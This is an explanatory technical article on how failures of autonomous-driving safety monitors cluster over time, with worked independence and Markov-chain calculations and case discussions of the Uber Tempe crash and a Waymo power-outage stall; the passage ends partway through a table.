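# Modelling the temporal dependence of safety monitor failures in closed-loop autonomous driving

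## What a safety monitor does and how its failures are usually counted

A safety monitor is a component of a self-driving car that checks, while the car is moving, whether the main driving software can still be trusted, and triggers a fallback such as emergency braking when it cannot. Engineers add monitors because they cannot otherwise establish that the main software is safe. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles to establishing that a network is safe: there is no full specification to test it against, its workings are opaque, it has too many possible inputs to test, and it can be wrong with high confidence.

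A car's safety depends on how often its monitor fails when it is needed. Safety engineers often estimate that frequency as though failures were independent. On the road, failures tend to cluster, since fog that hides an obstacle in one camera image will probably hide it in the next. This temporal dependence changes how we should model a monitor and how much we can conclude from a given amount of testing.

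### The driving function, the monitor and the fallback

The driving function, which some papers call the controller, is the main software that perceives the road, plans and steers. Suppose a car's driving function uses only camera images, at ten images (frames) per second. The car's monitor runs two checks. One compares each image with the driving function's training images and raises an alarm if the new image looks unfamiliar. The other uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and raises an alarm if the gap to an obstacle ahead is shorter than the car's stopping distance. Either alarm triggers the fallback, which here is emergency braking.

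The LiDAR half of this car is based on a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022), which studied how the driving function and its monitor interact. A single neural network did all the driving. The monitor used ordinary code without machine learning. It tracked objects over two successive laser scans, estimated their relative speed and braked when the distance became too short. The study gave the monitor its own sensor and a simple program because a monitor that shares the driving function's sensor may make the same mistakes, and a complicated monitor is hard to verify.

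Production cars have the same general arrangement with more parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the BMW Personal Pilot L3, which computes safety constraints separately from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback trajectory if the car violates two or more of them. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that first looks for a recovery manoeuvre and brakes only if no candidate passes its checks. The paper concedes that this braking does not carry the same assurance as a verified manoeuvre. Fallbacks also carry risks. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control back to a human is hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway.

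### Kinds of monitor

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* that the correct answer, such as whether a pedestrian is present, is not available while the car is driving, so every monitor relies on indirect signs that the driving function is wrong.

**Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors** look for inputs that differ materially from the training data. A common type uses a second network, trained to compress and rebuild ordinary road images, and flags an image as unfamiliar if the rebuilding error is large. Other detectors record which neurons the training images activate and raise an alarm at a new pattern. The network's own confidence score is a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. When Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing, it assigned a probability between 0.95 and 1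 to some digit in about 4,000 of them. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some OOD inputs are harmless and that networks also make errors on familiar inputs.

**Uncertainty checks** estimate how uncertain the network's output is. One popular method runs the network several times on the same image, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. Ferreira and colleagues judge that provably accurate methods are too slow for real-time use, and that the faster approximations either still need too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

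**Consistency checks** compare one source of information with another. A monitor can compare the camera's picture of the road with LiDAR points, or compare successive frames, since a real car does not vanish and reappear every tenth of a second. A recent variant is for driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compared the stated reasoning with the planned path in 100 cases, 9 of them unsafe. The versions that worked only in the car's own coordinates flagged 5 or 6 of the unsafe cases, while monitors that did not read the reasoning flagged 0 to 4. However, those versions also flagged 28 to 44 of the 91 safe cases. The detection figures are rough because there were only nine unsafe cases.

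**Collision checks** test only whether the planned action would lead to a crash, regardless of why the driving function might be wrong. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a layer of rules after a learned planner. The layer rejects, for example, paths that leave the drivable surface or touch another road user's predicted position. In simulation, it reduced collisions by 95% but increased passive (overcautious) behaviour by 29.5%.

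### What counts as a failure

A missed detection occurs when the monitor raises no alarm although it should have. A false alarm is an alarm without need. Coverage is the share of hazards caused by the driving function that the monitor both detects and averts, so an alarm that comes too late to prevent the crash does not add to it. (Machine-learning papers sometimes use the same word for the share of inputs on which the monitor stays inactive, as *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) records. That is a different quantity.)

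Reducing missed detections tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and protect the car across a wide range of conditions, but that a conventional design cannot meet all three requirements. Useful monitors fall between one that prevents every collision by never letting the car move and one that avoids all false alarms by never intervening. False alarms are also a safety risk, because unnecessary hard braking can lead to a rear-end collision.

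An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which a car's designers claim that it is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show how this domain differs from what the network has learned. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign with only a handful of training images is inside it but may still be unlike what the network has learned. An operating condition is narrower than a domain. It is the current state of weather, light, road or traffic, which lasts for many frames and affects how often the driving function and the monitor fail. Light fog, for example, may be well within the domain and still be a bad condition for the camera.

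Failure rates also need a unit, and a number that looks good in one unit can look poor in another. The usual ones are:

- the frame, a single image or sensor reading;
- the demand, a single hazardous situation in which the monitor ought to act, however many frames it lasts;
- the mile (or kilometre, or hour) of driving.

Terrosi and colleagues use all three kinds in one study. They report coverage per crash that the driving function would have caused, crashes per kilometre, and false alarms as a fraction. Coverage ranges from 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the traffic and the version of the driving function, and the false-alarm fraction ranges from 0.004 to 0.010. If the false-alarm fraction refers to simulation steps, as their description suggests, then 0.005 at ten steps per second means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, which is too often for passengers to accept.

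Converting between units requires assumptions. Many single-frame errors have no consequences. For motorway driving, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculated that only 19.9% of severe perception errors could become vehicle failures, because usually nothing dangerous is near enough. Some requirements therefore apply to short sequences. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the system miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. A detector that missed 7% of images independently would exceed that limit in about 4% of sequences, more than the 1% allowed.

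In open-loop testing, engineers replay recorded drives, so the next image is the same whatever the software decides. On the road, and in a simulator that responds to steering and braking, the loop is closed, meaning that the car's actions change its later inputs. This makes it harder to compare the same trip with and without a monitor. In Terrosi and colleagues' experiments, a false alarm early in the trip would have slowed the car, and it might never have met the hazard in question. They therefore recorded each trip and replayed the same actions, with emergency braking enabled only for the last two seconds before the crash.

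### The independence calculation

The usual estimate of how safe a monitored car is starts from one multiplication:

accident rate = rate of hazards from the driving function × (1 − coverage)

In the default traffic of Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, one deliberately immature version of the driving function crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the monitor's coverage was 0.76. Multiplying the crash rate by the uncovered fraction gives 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.12 crashes per kilometre. The formula is appealing because engineers can estimate its two factors separately, with far less testing than they would need to measure a very low accident rate directly.

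Coverage in turn depends on how many chances the monitor gets. Suppose that in the example car braking still works if the alarm comes within half a second of the hazard's appearance. That is five frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. Let x be the probability that the monitor misses the hazard in a randomly chosen frame. If a miss in one frame tells us nothing about the next, the probability of k misses in a row is x multiplied by itself k times:

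P(k misses in a row) = xᵏ

With x = 0.01 and k = 5, this gives 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, so the monitor misses one hazard in ten billion. If the driving function causes one hazard every 10,000 miles, the car would have one accident every 10¹⁴ miles. By this calculation, a monitor that is wrong in one frame out of a hundred, which is ordinary for a neural network, makes the car almost perfectly safe.

Published safety analyses use calculations of this type. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers an aircraft system that watches for No Entry signs during taxiing and must recognise a sign in at least 6 of 12 images. The target is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. By the binomial formula for independent trials, the detector can then miss up to about 12% of single images, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki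 and colleagues, 2021) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. To cause a crash, the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames: nine in a row before the tracking software loses it, and five more during which the car fails to brake. With at most 55 frames in the approach and a miss rate of up to 6.7% per frame, the probability of this is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ if misses are independent.

Engineers apply the same multiplication across sensors. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), two independent sensing systems that each fail once in 10⁴ hours fail together once in 10⁸ hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes only approximate independence. It bounds the probability that a majority of three systems err together by 3cp², where p is the error probability of each system and c allows for some dependence. The accuracy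 of the bound depends on the value of c, which has to be established from data.

Two assumptions carry the calculation for a single monitor.

The accident formula treats coverage as constant. It is exact if coverage refers to the hazards the car actually meets, but it goes wrong when engineers measure coverage on one mix of hazards and apply it to another. Suppose a monitor averts 99% of hazards in clear weather and 50% in fog. If 1% of the test hazards occur in fog, it fails on about 1.5% of them. If 20% of the hazards on the road occur in fog, the same monitor fails on about 10.8%, roughly seven times the rate in testing. The mix also shifts when engineers retrain the driving function, as Terrosi and colleagues observed in their simulation.

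The power formula is valid only if frames are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not change the chance of a miss in the next. In the calculations above, Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but for an unusual car they expect that one miss will probably mean a miss in every later frame. Pai states that successive video images are correlated and that his independence condition is not met. He defends the formula on the grounds that he uses it only to set requirements, which engineers must verify on realistic, correlated data. This defence holds if they check the target for the whole taxi operation. Checking only the limit for single images is not enough, because a detector that missed one sign in a thousand in every image of that sign could satisfy the limit and still exceed the overall target five times over.

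The harm done by the assumption depends on how small the calculated probability is. In the example car, one hazard in a thousand might occur in a condition that blinds the monitor for all five frames. If the monitor independently misses about 0.9% of frames in the remaining hazards, its overall miss rate per frame is still x = 0.01, so counting single frames would not distinguish it from the monitor in the first calculation.

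| Misses in a row | All frames independent | One hazard in 1,000 blinds the monitor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 1 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³ | 10,000,000 |

The car now has one accident per 10⁷ miles instead of one per 10¹⁴. Almost all of the risk comes from the rare blinding condition, and more frames do not reduce it.

A run of k misses cannot be more probable than a miss in its first frame, so its true probability is at most x. The independence formula gives xᵏ, so it can understate the true probability by a factor of up to x/xᵏ. This maximum factor grows as the monitor's per-frame miss rate falls. Over five frames, it is 16 for a poor monitor with x = 0.5 and a hundred million for one with x = 0.01. The actual factor depends on the monitor's persistence, the probability that a miss is followed by another miss, which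 a Markov chain can describe.

Ordinary testing may not expose the mistake. A trial with 500 hazards yields 2,500 frames and about 25 misses, enough for a fair estimate of x. But there is about a 61% chance that none of those hazards falls in the blinding condition.

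## Why failures cluster in time while a car is driving

Engineers found clustered failures in conventional software long before neural networks drove cars. Their explanation starts from the input space, the set of all inputs a program could receive. Some of these inputs make a faulty program produce a wrong result. Ammann and Knight (1988), in *Data diversity*, examined the regions of the input space where certain experimental programs failed. Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, gave experimental and theoretical evidence that failing inputs can form contiguous patches, or "blob" defects.

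The inputs of a control system change gradually. A car's position, speed and camera image are almost the same as they were a tenth of a second earlier, so its inputs trace a continuous path, or trajectory, through the input space. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) describes how trajectories enter a failure region, a patch of inputs that cause failures, and stay there for a while. Such regions matter little in a program that answers unrelated requests, because its inputs don't follow a continuous path.

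Suppose the example car's monitor misses a stopped lorry whenever the lorry is between 40 and 60 metres away. Approaching from 100 metres at 50 km/h, the car receives about 72 frames, of which about 14 fall inside that band. The monitor therefore misses the lorry in about 20% of the frames, all in one unbroken run. If misses at that rate were independent, the probability of missing the lorry in 14 given frames in a row would be 0.2¹⁴, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

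*Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, which Littlewood and Strigini wrote for the European Space Agency in 1997, lists several reasons why another failure is more likely after the first. The first failure may have corrupted the program's stored data, or the computer may be overloaded. The inputs may also have entered a connected region on which the program fails, or a region that is hard for programmers to handle correctly and so contains more failing inputs. For a car, we can group the causes into four types: lasting conditions, the car's own actions, errors held in memory, and conditions that many cars share.

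Clustering can make a system more likely to run without failure than the independence calculation suggests. Suppose a program fails in 1% of frames. If its failures are independent, it gets through 100 frames without failure about 37% of the time. If the same failures come in bursts of ten, it does so about 90% of the time, because they fall on fewer separate occasions. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warn that assuming independence can make predictions of failure-free operation too pessimistic. The example car's monitor, by contrast, fails only if it misses five frames in a row, so the length of bursts matters as well as their frequency.

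### Conditions that last

At 50 km/h, the example car takes about 22 seconds, or 216 frames, to cross a 300-metre bank of fog. Driving down a straight 500-metre street in low sun takes 360 frames. All that time, the camera image has less contrast than most of the training images, and both the driving function and any monitor that relies on the camera are more likely to be wrong.

Fog can make misses cluster even if one miss does not cause another. Suppose 2% of frames are foggy, and the monitor misses half of those and one in a thousand clear frames. Its overall miss rate is then about 1.1%. After a miss, however, there is a 91% chance that the car is in fog, so the chance of another miss in the next frame is about 46%. Knowing which frames were foggy would explain all the clustering in this example, because we could then treat the misses within the fog as independent.

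An unfamiliar object is harder to deal with because a network tends to give similar answers to similar images, and an overturned trailer looks much the same from one frame to the next. Knowing that the trailer is there does not make the errors in those frames independent, so a monitor that votes over the last five frames may get the same wrong answer five times. The unusual car that Salay and colleagues discuss is an example.

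### Actions that shape the next input

Many driving functions learn by imitation, using a network trained on recordings of an expert driver to choose the actions that the expert chose. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate training example. If the resulting network steers slightly wrong, the car might end up 30 centimetres too far to the left. Expert drivers rarely leave the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images from this position. The network is therefore less accurate there and may steer further left, where the images are even less familiar.

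Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can become. Their bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a wrong action in the situations the expert meets, let T be the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then:

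cost of the learned driver ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuition for why the expected number of failures can grow with the square of the drive's length. Suppose that the network has probability ε of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers from it. The first mistake then comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils that step and all later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps in a drive of T steps. When Tε is small, the expected number of spoiled steps is about T²ε/2. With ε = 0.0001 and ten frames per second, that is about 0.5 spoiled frames in a ten-second drive and 48 in a hundred-second drive. If each mistake affected only its own frame, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1.

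The bound is a worst case. Ross and colleagues note that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems, but they also show that if the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the learned driver's total extra cost is at most uTε. This is linear in the horizon T as long as u does not grow with T. Here, ε is the error rate in the situations that the learned driver itself reaches, so it cannot be measured from recordings of the expert. The extra cost of recovering depends on the mistake. A car that is 30 centimetres off-centre can usually return within a second or two, but a car that has passed its last chance to brake cannot recover.

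Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to achieve a low error rate in those situations. The learned driver drives, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the network retrains on the old and new examples together. They tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The benefit depends on whether the driver can recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* found that, in the worst case, a learner that can ask the expert for the correct action does no better than one that only has recordings of the expert.

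Later work showed that training on recordings alone can sometimes avoid quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed how the network's shortfall relative to the expert grows with the horizon when the number of recorded drives is fixed, instead of the error per step. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, a training penalty that is large when the network gives a low probability to the expert's action. The shortfall then grows only linearly if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and a single network that can represent the expert's behaviour handles every step. Growth can be quadratic again if the expert's choices are partly random or a separate rule governs each step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall, measured relative to the length of the task, did not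 increase with the horizon.

It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to driving, because human drivers do not always act the same way in the same situation and steering is continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in continuous control the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the physical system is stable, because feedback between the system and an imperfect network creates instability. The same paper finds that expert data with good coverage of the possible situations avoids the problem. Foster and colleagues think that the instabilities of learning from recordings probably arise in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

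A driving function that combines a learned network with a conventional lane-keeping controller should be less prone to clustered failures, since the controller steers the car back towards familiar positions. Error rates from open-loop tests may still be misleading, because a replayed human drive contains only the situations the human reached.

### Errors held in memory

A driving function cannot work from single frames alone. It needs a tracker, which links detections of the same object over time and estimates where the object is going, and usually filters, which smooth noisy measurements. Both store information from the past, so an error in one frame can cause more errors in later frames.

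Suppose a filter estimates the speed of the car ahead by taking 80% of its previous estimate and 20% of the new measurement. A single measurement that is wrong by 10 m/s puts the estimate off by 2 m/s. The error then falls by a fifth in each frame, so it stays above 0.5 m/s for seven frames. If a monitor counts any error above 0.5 m/s as a failure, one bad measurement causes seven failures in a row, even without fog or a steering error. A filter that gave more weight to new measurements would recover faster but would react more strongly to noise.

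Losing information about the past can be just as harmful, as in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's own automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct how the system had classified her. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

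| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
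| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The repeated "stationary" occurred because the system was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever it changed the object's classification. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the system treated her as a new object with no known movement. For 4.1 seconds, no prediction put her in the car's path. At the example car's ten frames per second, that would be 41 wrong frames in a row.

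The lost history was only part of the problem. When the pedestrian's label stayed the same for long enough, the system did use her earlier positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB, its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software therefore could not handle the situation at any point in the approach, and losing her history made it worse. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

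The system also suppressed braking for one second after it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. It used that second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. The operator had been looking down and took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

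The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which did not depend on Uber's tracker but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but the result still supports giving a monitor its own memory as well as its own sensors.

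### Conditions that many cars share

Fog over a city affects every car there, and cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistakes in it. Cars can also depend on the same infrastructure or remote staff, which links their failures even when they are kilometres apart.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit San Francisco, where Waymo operates robotaxis. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage began with a substation fire and affected 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped before intersections with their hazard lights on, and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them.

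Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. According to Waymo, the outage also caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company paused its service and, according to a second report by Fortune (2025), resumed it on Sunday evening.

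A backlog makes cars fail together even if each one behaves reasonably. Suppose remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive five. If an outage raises requests to 40 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits ten minutes for an answer. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar dependence in telephone exchanges, where an event in one area can cause a surge of calls to that area.

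The weak point here was the fallback. Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one car, but its safety depends on how many other cars are asking. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, another dependence the cars share, and warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block emergency vehicles in an earthquake or fire.

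We cannot estimate how often the cars failed, because Waymo gives no number of stalled cars and Fortune could not establish how many were on the road. The explanation for the failures also comes from Waymo itself. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo planned to update the software in all its cars. Such an update can remove a weakness from every car at once, or add one if the update is faulty.

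### Telling the causes apart

The four causes can produce similar bursts in a failure log, but they respond differently to a few tests.

| Cause | Link between successive failures | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting condition | The fog, glare or object is still there | Clustering shrinks when engineers compare only frames from the same condition |
| The car's own actions | An earlier action moved the car into an unfamiliar situation | Failures are rarer on a replayed human drive than when the software drives the same road |
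| Memory | A tracker or filter holds an error or has lost its history | Restarting the tracker, or restoring its history, changes the output on identical frames |
| Shared condition | One event affects several cars | Failures in different cars coincide in time |

Engineers can misread each of these signs. If they replay the software's own drive instead of a human's, the recording already contains the unfamiliar situations that the software steered into, so the failures recur and look like the effect of a lasting condition. An unrecorded condition, such as a dirty lens, can look like an error in memory. Causes can also combine, as they did in Tempe. Running the logged sensor data through a version of the tracker that keeps its history would show how much the design rule contributed, at least until the car would have braked and the recorded inputs would no longer apply.

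Repeating a test is a poor substitute for varying it. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Bishop's analysis suggests why a long record without failures can mislead. When inputs drift at random, the probability of failure falls as the time since the last failure grows, presumably because the input trajectory has moved away from the failure region. The defect remains and will cause another failure if the trajectory returns.

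Littlewood and Strigini point out that real inputs come in trajectories, so tests that remove the dependence by resetting the software before each one and choosing unrelated inputs no longer represent real operation. They propose making each test long enough to be independent of the next. For a car, one test might be a whole approach to an obstacle or a whole foggy drive.

The appropriate model also depends on whether failures cluster because of persistence or feedback. The car's driving does not affect fog, so engineers can estimate from recorded drives how often fog begins and how long it lasts, then use the same estimates to assess a new monitor. A Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state, is a natural starting point. If the tracker's memory matters, the state has to include what the tracker has stored, because what happens next depends on more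 than the current frame.

In closed-loop driving, the probability of the next state depends on what the car does. A new monitor that brakes earlier will change the distances, speeds and camera images that follow, so failure statistics collected with the old monitor may no longer hold. A model of the failures must therefore include the car's actions, and engineers need closed-loop data to fit it.

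Even fog involves some feedback, because the monitor can change how many frames the car spends in it. At 50 km/h, the car crosses the 300-metre bank in 216 frames. If the monitor slows it to 25 km/h, the crossing takes 432. The slower car has more time to stop for each obstacle, but the monitor has twice as many frames in which to raise a false alarm.

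## Two-state Markov models of error bursts

The simplest model in which failures can cluster has two states, missing and detecting, and the monitor's state in each frame depends on its state in the previous frame. The model describes how often bursts of misses begin and how long they last, but not what causes them, so it treats a burst caused by fog the same as one caused by a tracker losing its history. It is simple enough that engineers can fit it to an ordinary failure log and calculate with it by hand.

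### The chain and its formulas

The chain has two parameters, the monitor's miss rate per frame x (also called its marginal failure probability) and its persistence λ, the probability that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next. Statisticians call this version the Klotz model, and its state is whether an error occurs in the frame. Communications engineers use the closely related Gilbert-Elliott model for bursts of errors on a noisy channel. Its two states are a good and a bad channel, and errors can occur in either, so the state can't be observed directly.

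The chain also needs the probability a that a miss follows a detection. Over a long drive, bursts begin as often as they end. They begin in a share (1 − x)a of frames and end in a share x(1 − λ), and setting the two equal gives:

a = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

If λ = x, then a = x as well, and the state in each frame is independent of the state in the previous one. Independent errors are therefore a special case of the chain.

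For a run of k misses, the first frame contributes a factor of x and every later frame a factor of λ:

P(k misses in a row) = x · λᵏ⁻¹

Under independence, the same probability is xᵏ. A better detector that halves x would therefore divide the five-frame estimate by 32 under independence, but would only halve it under the Markov chain if λ stays the same.

A burst ends after each frame with probability 1 − λ, so its length follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/(1 − λ) frames. The probability that it lasts at least k frames is λᵏ⁻¹.

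The correlation between neighbouring frames compares the probability that the monitor misses both, xλ, with the x² that independence would give. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single frame, x(1 − x), gives:

correlation = (λ − x) / (1 − x)

For frames further apart, the correlation is this number raised to the power of the distance in frames.

### An hour with a monitor that fails in bursts

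Suppose the example car's monitor has x = 0.01 and λ = 0.9 at ten frames per second. Its average burst lasts ten frames, or one second, and the correlation between misses in neighbouring frames is about 0.90. One second after a miss, the probability of a miss is still about 35%. After five seconds it is 1.5%, close to its ordinary level of 1%.

The probability that the monitor misses ten given consecutive frames is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.004, compared with 10⁻²⁰ under independence. The probability that it misses all five frames in which the example car can still brake is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0066. With one hazard every 10,000 miles, the car would have an accident about every 1.5 million miles. The independence calculation gave 10¹⁴ miles for a monitor with the same single-frame miss rate.

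An hour of exposure, meaning an hour in which there is something to detect, contains 36,000 frames. A burst begins in a fraction x(1 − λ) = 0.001 of them, which gives 36 bursts an hour. About 39% of bursts last at least ten frames (one second), so roughly 14 bursts an hour are that long. The table shows how the results change with λ when x is fixed at 0.01.

| λ | Mean burst (frames) | Chance of missing 5 given frames | Chance of missing 10 given frames | Bursts of 1 second or more, per hour |
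|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.6 × 10⁻³ | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 |

The last column rises and then falls as λ increases, because longer bursts must be rarer if the total number of misses stays the same. The number of bursts of at least k frames peaks at λ = (k − 1)/k, which is 0.9 for ten frames. If x is 0.01, a chain of this kind therefore averages at most 14 such bursts an hour, whatever the value of λ. The chance of missing every frame in a given run keeps rising towards x as λ increases. This chance is the right measure when a lorry suddenly comes into view at braking distance. The number of long bursts matters more when the car follows another vehicle for an hour, because every burst then happens while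 the car is exposed to the hazard.

The same chain describes false alarms. *MTBF Model for AVs* counts perception errors as Poisson events, which occur independently at a constant average rate, but it suggests including the duration of false alarms as a refinement. In the German motorway recordings it analysed, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and kept the car braking hard. With a false-alarm fraction of 0.005, which is within the range that Terrosi and colleagues measured, and λ = 0.9, the chain gives 18 bursts of false alarms an hour, about seven of which last a second or longer. If errors were independent, a false alarm that long would practically never happen.

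Misses can be dangerous without being consecutive. Pai's taxiing aircraft has to recognise a sign in at least 6 of 12 images, so it fails if it misses seven or more. With a miss rate of 10% per image, the probability of failure is 0.005% if misses are independent, well below his target of 0.02%. A Markov chain with the same miss rate and an illustrative λ of 0.9 gives about 8%.

### Estimating x and λ from labelled drives

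To fit the chain, engineers need recorded sequences with each frame labelled to show whether there was something to detect and whether the monitor detected it. They then count pairs of neighbouring frames. Suppose an hour of recording has 36,000 such frames, with 360 misses in 36 separate bursts. The estimate of x is 360/36,000 = 0.01. The last miss of each burst is followed by a detection and the other 324 misses are followed by another miss, so the estimate of λ is 324/360 = 0.9. This equals one minus the ratio of bursts to misses.

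The last frame of one recording and the first frame of the next are not neighbours, so they must not be counted as a transition. If a recording stops in the middle of a burst, its final miss has no successor and must not count as the end of a burst. Frames of empty road lower x, because the monitor had nothing to miss. The value of λ depends on the frame rate. A detector that runs at 20 frames per second and has the same one-second bursts has λ = 0.95. If the example car used only every second image, λ would be about 0.81, so skipping frames does little to remove the dependence.

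Estimating λ requires frames in their original order. Accuracy on a shuffled set of unrelated images can give a good estimate of x but contains no information about λ.

Clustering also makes the estimates less precise. For a chain with correlation r between neighbours, the variance of the estimated x is (1 + r)/(1 − r) times its value under independence. That factor is about 19 here, so the 36,000 frames give about as precise an estimate of x as 1,900 independent frames would. The standard error is 0.0023, compared with 0.0005 under independence. For λ, the standard error is about 0.016, so values from 0.87 to 0.93 are compatible with the data. Across that range, the probability of ten misses in a row varies only from 0.003 to 0.005, but the probability of 50 in a row varies from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 26. Engineers who need a safe bound can choose pessimistic values of x and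 λ.

Because labelling is expensive, some researchers have tried to estimate sensor reliability without it. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compares sensors that watch the same area with one another. It converts the lists of detected objects in a Waymo dataset into a map that records only whether each part of the surroundings is occupied, then fits a model of the sensors' reliability to that map. Some of the estimates came close to the sensors' actual reliability, but they were not robust to changes in the parameters. The approach also has a basic difficulty with shared errors, since two sensors that miss the same object agree with each other.

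### Burst lengths that the chain gets wrong

With a single λ, a burst that has lasted five seconds is as likely to end in the next frame as one that has just begun. Real bursts often behave differently. The monitor that misses a lorry between 40 and 60 metres away produces a burst of about 14 frames on every approach at 50 km/h. A chain with the same mean burst length would make 62% of bursts shorter than 14 frames and 35% longer.

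A mixture of causes is a more serious problem for the model, because the model then misrepresents the long bursts. Suppose that the 36 bursts in the labelled hour consist of 33 short ones with a mean length of two frames and three long ones with a mean length of 98 frames. The total is still 360 misses, so the estimates are still x = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, but the fitted chain describes this monitor badly.

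| | Fitted chain | Mixture of flickers and blind spells |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of 1 second or more, per hour | 14 | 2.8 |
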